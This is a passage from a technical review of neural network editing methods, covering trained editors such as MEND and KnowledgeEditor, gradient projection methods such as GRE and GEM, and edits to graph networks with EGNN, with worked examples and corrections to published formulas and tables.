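The fourth step is unusual because the gradient shows how to change the starting weights to improve the whole edit. The method also learns the size of the editing steps this way.

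After training, Sinitsin and colleagues repeated their test of 1,000 separate edits with random labels. Every edit again succeeded, and average drawdown was 0.86 points, compared with 1.77 for the ordinary network edited by the same rule. Before editing, the two networks had almost the same test error, 6.31% for the specially trained one and 6.3% for the ordinary one. Raising c_loc from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced drawdown to 0.65 points but raised the initial test error to 7.19%. Training took about 2.5 times as long as usual.

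Part of the benefit of training for editability can come from additional training of any kind. Correcting the real mistakes of a pretrained ImageNet classifier lowered accuracy by 4.5 points per edit, but the drop was only 1.6 points for a control network trained further just to imitate the original's predictions. Training for editability reduced the drop much further, to between 0.15 and 0.31 points.

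The method's main drawback is that it changes the network before anyone asks for a correction. Differentiating through the edits also takes so much memory that Mitchell and colleagues could not run the method on models with 2.7 billion or more weights.

### A second network that predicts the update

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, left the original model alone and trained a separate network, KnowledgeEditor, to produce the weight change. If g is this editor and φ its weights, the problem is

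minimise over φ: Σ L(θ′; x̂, a) subject to C_KL(θ, θ′) ≤ m, with θ′ = θ + g(x, y, a; φ)

Here x is the question, y is the old answer and a is the new answer. The sum runs over the question and, in one version, its paraphrases x̂. C_KL measures the KL divergence from the old predictions to the new ones on other inputs.

To make an edit, KnowledgeEditor reads the question with both answers and receives the gradient of the target loss. For every weight matrix it then computes

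ΔW = s·(A ⊙ G + B)

where G is the gradient, ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that can switch the whole change off. The editor builds each of the matrices A and B from two vectors, which keeps its own size manageable. It had 54 million weights for a model with 110 million.

De Cao and colleagues trained the editor with a Lagrangian, using gradient descent to adjust its multiplier, and estimated the KL divergence from sampled inputs. They started with a loose limit, m, because a tight one might have prevented training from converging. Whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90% of validation edits, they multiplied m by 0.8. For fact-checking, m fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

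The fact-checking experiment used a BERT model that judges whether a claim is true, and each edit reversed one verdict. The researchers measured how many edits succeeded, how many other predictions stayed the same, and how many verdicts on paraphrases of the claim also changed.

| Method | Success | Other predictions kept | Paraphrases changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 100% | 87.0% | 95.6% |
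| Fine-tuning the first layer | 100% | 99.4% | 42.2% |
| Fine-tuning all layers with Zhu and colleagues' weight limit | 100% | 94.1% | 83.3% |
| Trained editor, limit on weight change | 99.1% | 45.1% | 99.0% |
| KnowledgeEditor, KL limit | 98.8% | 98.1% | 82.7% |
| KnowledgeEditor, KL limit, trained with paraphrases | 98.5% | 98.6% | 95.3% |

The two trained editors without paraphrases differ only in what the limit applies to. The one that limited the length of the weight change preserved fewer than half of the other predictions, which is strong evidence that a limit on weights does not necessarily protect outputs. However, the same table shows that a weight limit improved ordinary fine-tuning. The difference may arise because fine-tuning stops as soon as the answer changes, whereas the trained editor learns to use any weight change its limit allows.

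Even KnowledgeEditor changed about one unrelated prediction in fifty with each edit. Average accuracy fell by only about 0.1%, so most of these changes would not have shown up in drawdown.

### Reshaping the fine-tuning gradient

KnowledgeEditor worked on small models but almost never succeeded when Mitchell and colleagues applied it to models with billions of weights. Their method, MEND, makes the editor's task much smaller by using the structure of the gradient. In a layer with weight matrix W, the gradient from a single token is a product of two vectors, δuᵀ. The vector u holds the layer's inputs, and δ holds the rate at which the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, the two vectors hold 20,000 numbers in total, compared with 100 million in the full gradient.

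A small network takes in u and δ and returns altered versions, ũ and δ̃. The edited matrix is

W̃ = W − α·δ̃ũᵀ

with a learned step size α. For several tokens, MEND adds up the corresponding products. At the start of training the small network returns its inputs unchanged apart from a rescaling, so MEND starts from roughly the fine-tuning gradient and learns how to improve on it.

Each round of training uses an example edit, a rewording of it and a randomly chosen unrelated input. The training loss is

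L_MEND = c_e·L_e + L_loc

where L_e is minus the log-probability of the desired answer to the rewording, and L_loc is the KL divergence from the old to the new predictions on the unrelated input. Mitchell and colleagues set c_e to 0.1 in all their experiments. MEND therefore has a fixed penalty and no threshold, unlike KnowledgeEditor. Training takes less than a day on one GPU, even for models with more than ten billion weights.

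In the passage-continuation experiment, MEND succeeded on 88% of edits to GPT-J and raised perplexity by 0.031, compared with 80% and 0.125 for plain fine-tuning. On GPT-Neo, MEND succeeded on 81% of edits, compared with 55% for fine-tuning, but it raised perplexity by 0.057, more than the 0.026 from fine-tuning with a KL penalty. These success rates include results on shortened versions of the edited passage, so they partly measure how well edits generalize.

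MEND and KnowledgeEditor use no retained data when they make an edit, so they don't check the edit's effect on that data. Their KL terms are averages over edits and inputs sampled during training, and a single edit can do much more damage than the average. The choice of samples also matters. After an edit correcting the name of Mexico's president, one MEND-edited model gave the new president's name for the vice president as well. Mitchell and colleagues attribute such errors to their randomly drawn unrelated inputs, which are rarely similar enough to the edit for the editor to learn which related predictions to leave unchanged.

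### Switching components off

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) edits image classifiers with COAR-Edit, a method that sets the weights of selected components to zero, without gradients or further training. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the components are 22,720 convolutional filters, each of which detects a pattern in its input.

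The method works with the margin, the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means a correct prediction. Shah and colleagues define a good edit as one that changes the margin by at least δ on average over target examples and by at most ε on average over reference examples. They take the absolute size of each change before averaging, so opposite changes can't cancel.

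To find an edit, one method switches off a random 5% of the filters, records the margin on an image, and repeats this 100,000 times. A linear regression on the results scores each filter's contribution to that image's margin. The method then compares the scores on the target image with those on a small set of reference images, and switches off the filters that harm the target most relative to the references. This ranking favours edits with small side effects but doesn't enforce the limit ε.

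Shah and colleagues changed one photograph's label from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen" by switching off three filters. They then corrected every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set, each in a separate edit to the original network. The median loss of accuracy was 0.2%, or about 100 of the 50,000 validation images, but the median doesn't show how much the worst edits reduced accuracy. In the pen example, the images whose margins changed most also showed pen-like objects. Shah and colleagues think switching off components is probably not the most effective way to edit a model, and present the experiment mainly as a test of their scores.

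### Trained editors after many edits

MEND (2021) performed worse on batches of corrections than on single ones. It computes a separate update for each correction and adds the updates together. On a small question-answering model, success fell from 98% for a single edit to 67% for 125 simultaneous edits, and the loss of accuracy grew from 0.2 to 1.2 points.

Long sequences of edits are much harder. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) describes a test that made 2,000 factual edits to a LLaMA model with eight billion weights, in successive batches of 100. On questions from the ZsRE dataset, MEND ended with a success rate under 1%. MALMEN, a later trained editor that combines the updates in a batch with a least-squares calculation, reached 40%. AlphaEdit, which calculates its updates from a formula and needs no trained editor, reached 94%. MEND did no better on the two other models tested.

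A likely reason is that standard training shows the editor only the original model. After several batches, the model's weights have changed, and the editor was not trained on the gradients they produce. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) therefore introduces RLEdit, which trains editors on whole sequences of edits. According to *UltraEdit* (2025), this training rewards success on new facts, preservation of unrelated information and retention of earlier edits, and penalizes large updates. Over 20 batches of 100 edits, it improved MEND's scores by an average of 23% and MALMEN's by 52%, although both started from poor results.

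MEND's way of transforming gradients may still be useful with this kind of training. *HiEdit* (2026) compared MEND-style and MALMEN-style editors trained for long sequences, and the MEND style scored 2.3% higher on average with RLEdit and 5.0% higher with HiEdit's own method. HiEdit also learns which layers to change for each edit. Changing at most half of the candidate layers worked at least as well as changing all of them.

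## How does gradient projection keep the training loss from rising?

Trained editors such as MEND learn in advance which updates tend to be harmless, then make the edit without using the retained data. Gradient projection uses the retained data during the edit, compressed into a single vector. This vector, called the anchor gradient, is the gradient of the average loss on the retained data, computed and stored before the edit. The algorithm then removes the part of each editing step that would raise this loss.

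Jiang and colleagues derive their version, Gradient Rewiring (GRE), from their constrained problem, which forbids a rise in the training loss and limits the average change in output. GRE prevents this rise only to first order, so the protection is reliable when the steps are small and the anchor gradient is recent.

### From the constrained problem to a formula

An unconstrained edit moves the weights by −a·g_target, where g_target is the gradient of the target loss and a is the step size. GRE moves them by −a·g and looks for a better direction g. Since an edit usually takes only a few steps, Jiang and colleagues assume that the weights stay close to θ₀ and replace both losses with straight-line approximations:

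L_target(θ₀ − a·g) ≈ L_target(θ₀) − a (g_target · g)

L_train(θ₀ − a·g) ≈ L_train(θ₀) − a (g_train · g)

To first order, the training loss doesn't rise as long as g_train · g ≥ 0, which means the angle between g and the anchor gradient g_train is at most 90 degrees.

A larger g_target · g lowers the target loss faster, but lengthening g can make this product arbitrarily large. GRE therefore uses the allowed g closest to g_target. No other allowed direction lowers the target loss more per unit of length.

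The prediction constraint needs one more approximation. To first order, the average output on the training set changes by −a·Jᵀg, where the matrix J holds the gradient of the average output for each class. The size of this change is at most a·‖J‖·‖g‖, where ‖J‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. A short g therefore guarantees a small average change, so Jiang and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty on the length of g:

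minimise over g: ½‖g − g_target‖² + (λ/2)‖g‖²

subject to g_train · g ≥ 0

The user fixes the penalty coefficient λ.

This is a quadratic program, meaning a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It has one unknown per weight, but its single constraint allows a much smaller formulation, the dual problem. A multiplier v ≥ 0 attaches the constraint to the objective:

½‖g − g_target‖² + (λ/2)‖g‖² − v (g_train · g)

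Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives

g = (g_target + v·g_train) / (1 + λ)

Substituting this back leaves v as the only unknown, and the best v is the non-negative number that makes g_target + v·g_train as short as possible. If g_target · g_train is already zero or positive, then v = 0 and GRE takes an ordinary gradient step, shortened by 1 + λ. Otherwise

v = −(g_target · g_train) / ‖g_train‖²

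and g is exactly perpendicular to the anchor gradient. Finding v takes only two dot products.

### A worked example

For example, a network with two weights might have g_target = (2, 1) and g_train = (−1, 1), with λ = 0 and a step size of 0.1. The plain step lowers the target loss by about 0.1 × (4 + 1) = 0.5. The dot product of the two gradients is −1, so the same step raises the training loss by about 0.1.

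The squared length of g_train is 2, so v = 0.5 and

g = (2, 1) + 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

This step lowers the target loss by about 0.45 and leaves the training loss unchanged to first order. To prevent the rise, the projection removes a tenth of the progress on the target. In general, it removes a fraction cos²φ of the progress, where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in exactly opposite directions, it removes all the progress and the edit can't begin.

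Jiang and colleagues' formula for GRE and their pseudocode both have a minus sign before v·g_train, but it should be a plus sign because v is never negative. In the example, the minus sign would give g = (2.5, 0.5), which raises the training loss by 0.2, twice as much as the plain step. Their formula for GRE+, an extension with several constraints, correctly has a plus sign.

### Gradient Episodic Memory

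The projection comes from continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, which keeps a few examples from every finished task. At each step on a new task, GEM recomputes the loss gradient on each old task's examples. It then replaces the new task's gradient with the closest one whose dot product with every old gradient is at least zero. The dual of this optimization problem has one unknown per old task, so an experiment with 20 tasks and 1.1 million weights had at most 19 unknowns.

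In one test, a network learned 20 tasks in sequence, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, and saw each example once. GEM ended with an average accuracy of 86%, compared with 53% for ordinary training. Accuracy on a task rose by an average of five percentage points after the network trained on later tasks. The constraints allow this improvement because they forbid only increases in the old losses. Training took 135 seconds instead of 11, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato identify the repeated computation of old gradients as the bottleneck.

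Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, reduced this computation by constraining only the average loss over all stored examples. A-GEM ran about 100 times faster than GEM, used about a tenth of the memory and had similar average accuracy. Its update is the same as GRE's with λ = 0, and the paper's proof confirms the plus sign. GRE differs mainly in correcting one example instead of learning a task, and in storing the old gradient instead of recomputing it at every step.

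Sign errors are easy to make in these derivations. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define a matrix of old gradients with a minus sign but write the constraint as if the sign were positive. *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory* (Zhou and Li, 2021) corrects the derivation of the dual problem. A numerical check like the one above takes a minute and would catch such an error in code.

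### One constraint for each part of the training set

Suppose the two halves of the example's training set have gradients (−3, 1) and (1, 1). Their average is (−1, 1), the same anchor gradient as before. The GRE step along (1.5, 1.5) keeps the average loss level, but it raises the loss on the first half by about 0.3 and lowers it on the second half by the same amount.

GRE+ splits the training set into K subsets and stores an anchor gradient for each. It then looks for the closest g that satisfies all K constraints:

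minimise over g: ½‖g − g_target‖² + (λ/2)‖g‖²

subject to g_k · g ≥ 0 for k = 1, …, K

The solution is g = (g_target + v₁g₁ + … + v_K·g_K) / (1 + λ), with every multiplier at least zero. A standard solver finds the multipliers from the dot products of the gradients with one another. In the example, only the constraint for the first half is active, with v₁ = 0.5, so

g = (2, 1) + 0.5 × (−3, 1) = (0.5, 1.5)

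The loss on the first half now stays level to first order, and the loss on the second half falls by about 0.2.

| Step | Fall in target loss | Change in average training loss | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.50 | −0.30 |
| GRE | 0.45 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| GRE+ | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |

The additional protection removes nearly half of the remaining progress on the target. Chaudhry and colleagues found a similar trade-off in continual learning. GEM's separate constraints led to less forgetting on the worst-affected task than a single average constraint, but lower average accuracy, because one task's constraint can block a step that would lower the average loss. As the number of tasks grew, the uncorrected gradient eventually violated at least one of GEM's constraints at almost every step.

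Constraints can also block an edit completely. If the two halves had gradients (−3, 1) and (1, −1), no direction would lower the target loss without raising the loss on one of the halves, and the closest allowed g would be zero. Such conflicts are less likely when GRE+ applies its few constraints to thousands of weights.

### The prediction constraint only changes the step size

The GRE formula divides the update by 1 + λ, so λ changes the update's size but not its direction. Setting λ to 1, for example, halves the step size. Since the algorithm repeats its steps until the target prediction is correct, a larger λ mostly makes it take more, shorter steps.

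The original prediction constraint limits ‖Jᵀg‖, which is large only if g moves the average output. Keeping this term as the penalty would have changed the update's direction, because it would have shortened the update mainly along directions that shift the average output and barely along others. Penalizing ‖g‖ instead shortens the update equally along all directions, including those that change no retained prediction. An edit can also exceed the tolerance δ by taking enough steps, whatever the value of λ.

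Jiang and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 50 and found that drawdown changed fairly little on most datasets. They conclude that λ doesn't need careful tuning. Based on the formula, a simpler explanation may be that λ has almost no effect beyond what the step size already provides. In practice, GRE enforces an approximate loss constraint and doesn't separately protect predictions.

### The anchor gradient goes stale

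The anchor gradient is the gradient of the training loss at the original weights. The true gradient changes once the first step moves the weights, but GRE keeps using the stored one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this can become a problem over long editing runs, and suggest re-estimating the gradient from a few critical training examples.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, give an exact account of what a stored gradient leaves uncontrolled. They divide the change in the old loss at each step into four parts:

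- the dot product of the stored gradient and the step, which the projection controls
- the error from using a sample of old data instead of all of it
- the error from using an old gradient instead of the current one
- the effect of curvature over the length of the step

Only the first part has a guaranteed sign. The other three can add up to a large rise in loss even if every step satisfies the constraint exactly.

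In one of their examples, the retained loss is half the sum of the squares of two weights. The weights start at (1, 0), where the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 0). The constraint permits ten steps of (0, 0.1) because each is perpendicular to this stored gradient, but they move the weights to (1, 1), where the loss has doubled to 1.0. If the algorithm recomputed the gradient before each step and moved perpendicular to the new one, ten steps of the same length would raise the loss only to 0.55.

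Smaller steps don't solve this problem on their own. Suppose an edit covers a total distance D in T equal steps, and β is an upper limit on the curvature. Under the bound that Ma and colleagues derive, the loss can rise by up to βD²/2 if the gradient is stored once, however small the steps are. If the gradient is recomputed at every step, the limit is βD²/(2T), which shrinks as the number of steps grows. Storing the anchor gradient once keeps GRE's computation low but removes this benefit of smaller steps.

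The original problem compares the final training loss with its value before the edit, but the condition g_train · g ≥ 0 only forbids a further rise from the current weights. If curvature has already raised the loss, the update does nothing to bring it back down. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) makes a related criticism of GEM, which uses its stored examples to set limits but never trains on them. Replay adds old examples to the training batches, which does bring the loss back down.

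### Near a minimum there is little to project

Editing starts from a trained network, and training drives the gradient of the training loss towards zero. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) therefore drops the gradient term and explains forgetting by curvature. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) makes the same approximation for language models, after checking that training losses and gradient norms are consistent with a model near a minimum. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) classes GEM and A-GEM as first-order methods and reports that dropping the gradient term is common practice.

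To second order, a movement Δ of the weights changes the training loss by

g_train · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. GRE controls only the first term. Suppose the anchor gradient in the worked example is a hundred times smaller, (−0.01, 0.01), and the curvature is 1 in every direction. The plain step then raises the training loss by 0.001 through the first term and by 0.025 through the second. The projected step removes the first term completely, but the second is still 0.0225. Most of the small improvement comes from the projected step being slightly shorter.

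The anchor gradient also goes stale much faster here. After that one projected step, the true gradient is (−0.16, −0.14), which points in a very different direction from the stored (−0.01, 0.01). The projection depends only on the anchor gradient's direction, not its length, so GRE keeps removing as much of each step as it would with a longer gradient, even though the stored direction is already wrong.

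Recomputing the gradient would then nearly stop the edit. With the new gradient, a second step of the same size would lower the target loss by only 0.03, compared with 0.45 for the first. This is correct under the constraint, because every small movement from a strict minimum of the training loss raises that loss. A constraint with no tolerance therefore permits no small edit there. GRE can still make the correction because its stored gradient doesn't reflect the rise. Real networks usually have many directions in which the loss is almost flat, so the conflict is less severe than in this example. An edit near a minimum still needs either a tolerance, as in CrispEdit, or a way to find the flat directions, which requires information about curvature.

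GRE+ gives more protection than GRE near a minimum. There, the gradients of equal-sized subsets may be large even though they sum to zero. The sum of the subset losses then can't change to first order, so if none of them may rise, each must stay level. For example, two halves with gradients (−2, 0) and (2, 0) give an anchor gradient of zero, so GRE leaves the plain step along (2, 1) unchanged. That step would raise the loss on the first half by 0.4 and lower it on the second by 0.4. GRE+ moves along (0, 1) instead, which changes neither loss and still lowers the target loss by 0.1. This seems the best theoretical reason to prefer GRE+, although GRE+ doesn't control curvature either.

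### Adam can undo the projection

The derivation assumes that the weights move along −g. Jiang and colleagues pass the rewired gradient to an optimizer, and many optimizers change its direction. Adam, the most common one, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. On the first step this ratio is just the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount.

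In the GRE+ example, the projected gradient (0.5, 1.5) moves both weights by 0.1, and the loss on the first half rises by 0.2. The unprojected gradient (2, 1) has the same signs and would have produced the same movement, so the projection has no effect on that step.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, measured a similar effect over longer training. They removed half of the gradient along directions that mattered for old data. This also shrank Adam's denominator along those directions, which should double the effective step size there. They measured an increase by a factor of 2.14. In a language model with 256 million weights that learned eight kinds of text in turn, ordinary projection reduced the forgetting score from 12.6 to 11.0. Using the projected gradient only in Adam's numerator, with the original gradient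 in the denominator, reduced it to 9.1. But when old and new data overlapped heavily, this method did worse than no protection unless the projection strength also adapted.

Another option is to project the update that Adam produces. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) does this for networks that learn a series of games, after finding that Adam caused severe forgetting when it received projected gradients. Ma and colleagues found the opposite in language models. They trained adapters, which are small added matrices, on a Mistral model with seven billion weights to label sentiment with codes, then counted how many answers the model still gave exactly as before. The projection used a fresh gradient at every step and either one constraint on the average old loss or one for each category of old answer.

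| Protection | 23 original answers kept | 120 further answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4% |
| One constraint, projection before Adam | 98% | 55% |
| One constraint, projection after Adam | 7% | 4% |
| Constraint per category, before Adam | 97% | 77% |
| Constraint per category, after Adam | 71% | 24% |
| Replay of old examples | 98% | 74% |

Projection after Adam protected much less, even though it controls the actual movement of the weights. The reason isn't clear. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, all 8,192 projected updates were within the tolerance, yet the Mistral model kept only about 4% of its old answers. This is strong evidence that satisfying a first-order constraint at every step does not ensure retention. However, these runs trained on 2,048 new examples over 128 updates, and an edit that takes three or four steps has less opportunity to go wrong.

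The separate constraints did better on the 120 further answers in both positions, which supports the idea behind GRE+. Even the best runs could be unstable partway through. With one constraint applied before Adam, the model kept only 30% of the 23 original answers after 16 updates, then recovered to 98% by the end.

### Memory and time

An anchor gradient has one number per weight, so GRE stores one extra vector the size of the network, and GRE+ stores K of them. This extra memory is negligible for the graph networks that Jiang and colleagues edit. They measured the time and peak memory of one edit to a GCN, a standard graph network, on a small and a large dataset.

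| Method | Flickr: time | Flickr: memory | ogbn-products: time | ogbn-products: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 67 ms | 707 MB | 2,374 ms | 14,702 MB |
| GRE | 64 ms | 696 MB | 2,401 ms | 17,337 MB |
| GRE+, five subsets | 155 ms | 699 MB | 2,591 ms | 17,339 MB |

The solver more than doubles the editing time on Flickr but adds only 9% on ogbn-products, where running the network takes most of the time. Memory use on ogbn-products rises by 18%, or about 2.6 GB, probably from computing the gradient over the whole training graph. Jiang and colleagues attribute the rise to the stored gradients and the solver, but these can't be the main cause. The network has only about 130,000 weights, so an anchor gradient takes roughly half a megabyte, and going from one anchor to five adds under 3 MB.

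For a large language model with eight billion weights at two bytes each, one anchor gradient takes 16 GB and five take 80 GB. Tekmen, Yin and Tong (2026), in *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA*, consider GEM impractical at this scale because it requires storing the gradients, running a solver at every step and computing dot products over all the weights. They apply the constraints only to adapter weights and replace the exact solver with a few approximate iterations on the GPU. On a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights, this cut the average projection time from 1.96 seconds to 0.002 seconds. Accuracy was 77.4% with either solver and 76.0% with a single averaged constraint, a difference well within the variation between runs. Accuracy on earlier tasks still fell by 10 or 11 points in all three versions.

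Measuring the training loss after an edit often takes fewer resources than storing more gradients. One pass over the retained data gives the actual loss, including the effects of curvature, a stale anchor gradient and the optimizer. If the loss has risen too far, the editor can undo the last step and try a shorter one or recompute the anchor gradient. GRE's published algorithm doesn't include this check and stops as soon as the target prediction is correct.

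## Why are graph networks hard to edit, and what has worked?

Jiang and colleagues developed GRE for graph neural networks, in which a single careless edit can destroy most of the model's accuracy. A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, such as papers linked by citations or products linked when customers buy them together. These networks usually perform node classification, in which some nodes have known labels and the network predicts the labels of the others from their features and links.

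### How a graph network uses links

At each layer, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, a process known as message passing. In a GCN, or graph convolutional network, one layer computes

H′ = ReLU(Ã·H·Θ)

Each row of the matrix H holds the numbers for one node, which in the first layer are the node's features. Multiplying by Ã replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of that row and the rows of the node's neighbours. The weight between nodes i and j is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is one plus the number of links node i has. Θ holds the trained weights, which are the same for every node, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Since each layer reaches one link further, a two-layer GCN also uses the neighbours of a node's neighbours.

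Suppose two papers cite only each other and have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). All the mixing weights are 1/2, so mixing gives both papers the features (0.5, 0.5). The two papers then get the same scores for any Θ, and an edit that changes the class of one also changes the class of the other. Without mixing, a gradient step on the first paper in a one-layer network changes only the weights for the first feature, so the second paper's scores stay the same.

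### The damage from one edit

In *Editable Graph Neural Network for Node Classifications*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared two graph networks, GCN and GraphSAGE, which use different rules for combining neighbours, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which classifies each node by its own features alone. For each edit, they chose a misclassified node that the model had not trained on and took gradient steps on it until the prediction was right. They did this 50 times, starting from the original network each time. The table shows average test accuracy before and after one edit.

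| Dataset | GCN | GraphSAGE | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (2,485 papers) | 89.4% → 84.4% | 86.6% → 82.1% | 71.8% → 68.3% |
| Flickr (89,250 images) | 51.2% → 13.9% | 49.0% → 17.2% | 46.8% → 36.7% |
| Reddit (232,965 posts) | 95.5% → 75.2% | 96.6% → 55.9% | 72.4% → 69.9% |
| ogbn-arxiv (169,343 papers) | 70.2% → 23.7% | 68.4% → 19.1% | 52.7% → 45.2% |

Message passing makes graph networks more accurate before an edit, but it also makes them lose far more accuracy when edited. On Flickr and ogbn-arxiv, the edited MLP is more accurate than either edited graph network. Drawdown also varies widely between edits. For a GCN on Amazon Computers, a graph of products bought together, the mean drawdown was 43 points with a standard deviation of 22.

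Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern on ogbn-arxiv. Their edits lowered accuracy by 54 to 62 points for three graph networks, but by only 1.9 points for an MLP.

The optimizer may account for some of the losses in the table. Liu and colleagues list Adam, with a learning rate of 0.01 for most models. If they used the same settings for plain edits, the first step moved nearly every weight in those models by about 0.01. On CIFAR-10, Adam caused eleven times as much drawdown as RMSProp. But the optimizer alone wouldn't explain why graph networks lose so much more than the MLP.

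### Spread through neighbours

An edit changes weights that the network applies at every node, whether or not that node is linked to the target. Message passing adds to the damage by making nodes' inputs more alike, as it does for the two papers above, so an update that moves the target's scores moves many other nodes' scores in the same direction. Liu and colleagues also blame message passing, but they describe it as spreading the edit from the target through the whole graph, which is slightly misleading.

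Their theoretical analysis supports this version. For a one-layer network with two classes, they find that editing the target node changes another node's prediction more when the two nodes' features have a larger dot product. A GCN mixes features between neighboring nodes before classifying them, which tends to make the features more similar. The analysis covers only a single small step, whereas real edits continue until the target's prediction changes.

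They also moved the weights of trained networks away from their original values and measured the KL divergence between the old and new outputs. On Cora and Flickr, the divergence rose steeply for the graph networks and much more gently for the MLP. Jiang and colleagues found that the training loss also rose much faster during edits to a GCN or GraphSAGE than during edits to an MLP. They attribute this to a larger distance between the target gradient and the training gradient. Near a minimum, however, the training gradient is close to zero, so that distance mostly measures the length of the target gradient rather than whether the two gradients conflict.

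If the damage from an edit spread along links, accuracy should fall most on nodes near the edited one. Zhong and colleagues measured a GCN's accuracy before and after an edit on nodes one, two and three links away from the edited node.

| Dataset | One link away | Two links away | Three links away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 73.4% → 54.8% | 77.9% → 64.6% | 80.3% → 72.9% |
| Coauthor-CS | 85.2% → 47.8% | 91.7% → 61.9% | 92.2% → 72.9% |
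| Amazon Photo | 73.2% → 27.6% | 80.9% → 27.0% | 82.7% → 27.8% |
| Amazon Computers | 54.4% → 31.3% | 71.9% → 19.9% | 79.7% → 21.2% |

The damage shrinks with distance on Cora and on Coauthor-CS, a graph of co-authors, but grows on the two Amazon graphs. The Amazon graphs have many more links per node, so three links may reach a large part of the graph, but the pattern looks more like a general shift in the model's predictions than like local spread. The number of links per node doesn't predict the damage well. The GCN lost 20 points on Reddit, which has about 100 links per node, and 46 points on ogbn-arxiv, which has about seven.

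### EGNN adds a small network and edits only that

Since the MLP was the more robust network and the graph networks were the more accurate ones, Liu and colleagues combined them in a method called EGNN:

1. Run the trained graph network once and store its output h for every node.
2. Add a small MLP with random weights. It takes only the node's own features x, and its output g(x) is added to the stored output, so the prediction comes from h + g(x).
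3. Train the MLP briefly on the training nodes. The loss combines cross-entropy with a KL term that keeps the combined predictions close to the original ones.
4. To make an edit, freeze the graph network and take gradient steps on the MLP's weights until the target prediction is correct.

With a GCN, average drawdown from one edit fell from 65.1 to 2.4 points on Amazon Photo, from 46.5 to 2.7 on ogbn-arxiv and from 37.3 to 6.3 on Flickr. Almost every edit still succeeded. Editable Neural Networks, which trains a network in advance to tolerate edits, lost more accuracy than plain gradient descent on six of the seven datasets where both could run. The exception was Flickr. The advance training alone cut the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 89.4% to 32%.

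EGNN also makes edits faster, because the gradient steps no longer involve the graph. For GraphSAGE on ogbn-arxiv, an edit took 175 milliseconds instead of 669 and used 260 MB of memory instead of 1,109. These savings depend on the stored outputs, which have to be recomputed when the links change.

The KL term applies only during the preparation in step 3, so nothing limits the damage during the edit. The MLP also does not use links, so if two nodes have the same features but different neighbours, every edit shifts their scores by the same amount, even if only one node's prediction was wrong.

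Liu and colleagues tested generality by flipping the labels of 10% of the training nodes in one class, training on the result and then correcting a single flipped node. Accuracy on the whole class rose substantially. On Flickr, that accuracy had been below 5% before the edit, which seems too low for 10% of wrong labels to explain. The network may have predicted the class very rarely, in which case any edit that made it predict the class more often would have raised accuracy. This is weaker evidence of generality than a test on nodes that closely resemble the target would provide.

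### GRE and GRE+ on single edits

The gradient projection methods GRE and GRE+ edit the graph network's own weights, unlike EGNN. Jiang and colleagues tested both with 50 single edits per dataset.

Their tables contain some errors. Accuracy after an edit plus drawdown should equal accuracy before it, but for the GCN on Amazon Computers the sum is about 88% for plain descent and GRE+ and 98% for GRE. GRE's printed drawdown of 51.72 is probably a typing error for 41.72, which would make its sum exactly 88%. The GRE and GRE+ entries add up to 70% for Reddit and 96% for ogbn-arxiv, but the GCN's accuracy before editing was 95.5% on Reddit and 70.2% on ogbn-arxiv, so the two datasets' entries are almost certainly swapped. The table below gives the GCN's drawdown with both corrections.

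| Dataset | Plain descent | GRE | GRE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5.03 | 4.02 | 0.56 |
| Coauthor-CS | 3.30 | 4.54 | 2.01 |
| Amazon Photo | 65.08 | 58.12 | 43.87 |
| Amazon Computers | 43.09 | 41.72 (printed as 51.72) | 40.25 |
| Flickr | 37.25 | 33.64 | 28.10 |
| Reddit | 20.32 | 18.16 | 15.39 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 46.50 | 45.26 | 35.85 |
| ogbn-products | 20.71 | 20.01 | 16.89 |

GRE+ did better than plain descent on every dataset, but the improvement from GRE is mostly small. On Cora, plain descent's drawdown had a standard deviation of 6.4 over 50 edits, so the standard error of its mean is about 0.9. GRE's one-point advantage could easily be chance, but the 4.5-point advantage of GRE+ is less likely to be. Small differences are also unreliable because Jiang and colleagues apparently rounded the starting accuracy before subtracting to get drawdown. For most GRE results, post-edit accuracy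 and drawdown add up to a whole number, such as 89.00 on Cora, where the accuracy before editing was 89.4%.

Jiang and colleagues seem to have reused Liu and colleagues' results for plain descent, since the figures are almost identical on every dataset except ogbn-products. The methods may therefore not have edited the same nodes, which weakens the comparison because drawdown varies so much from node to node.

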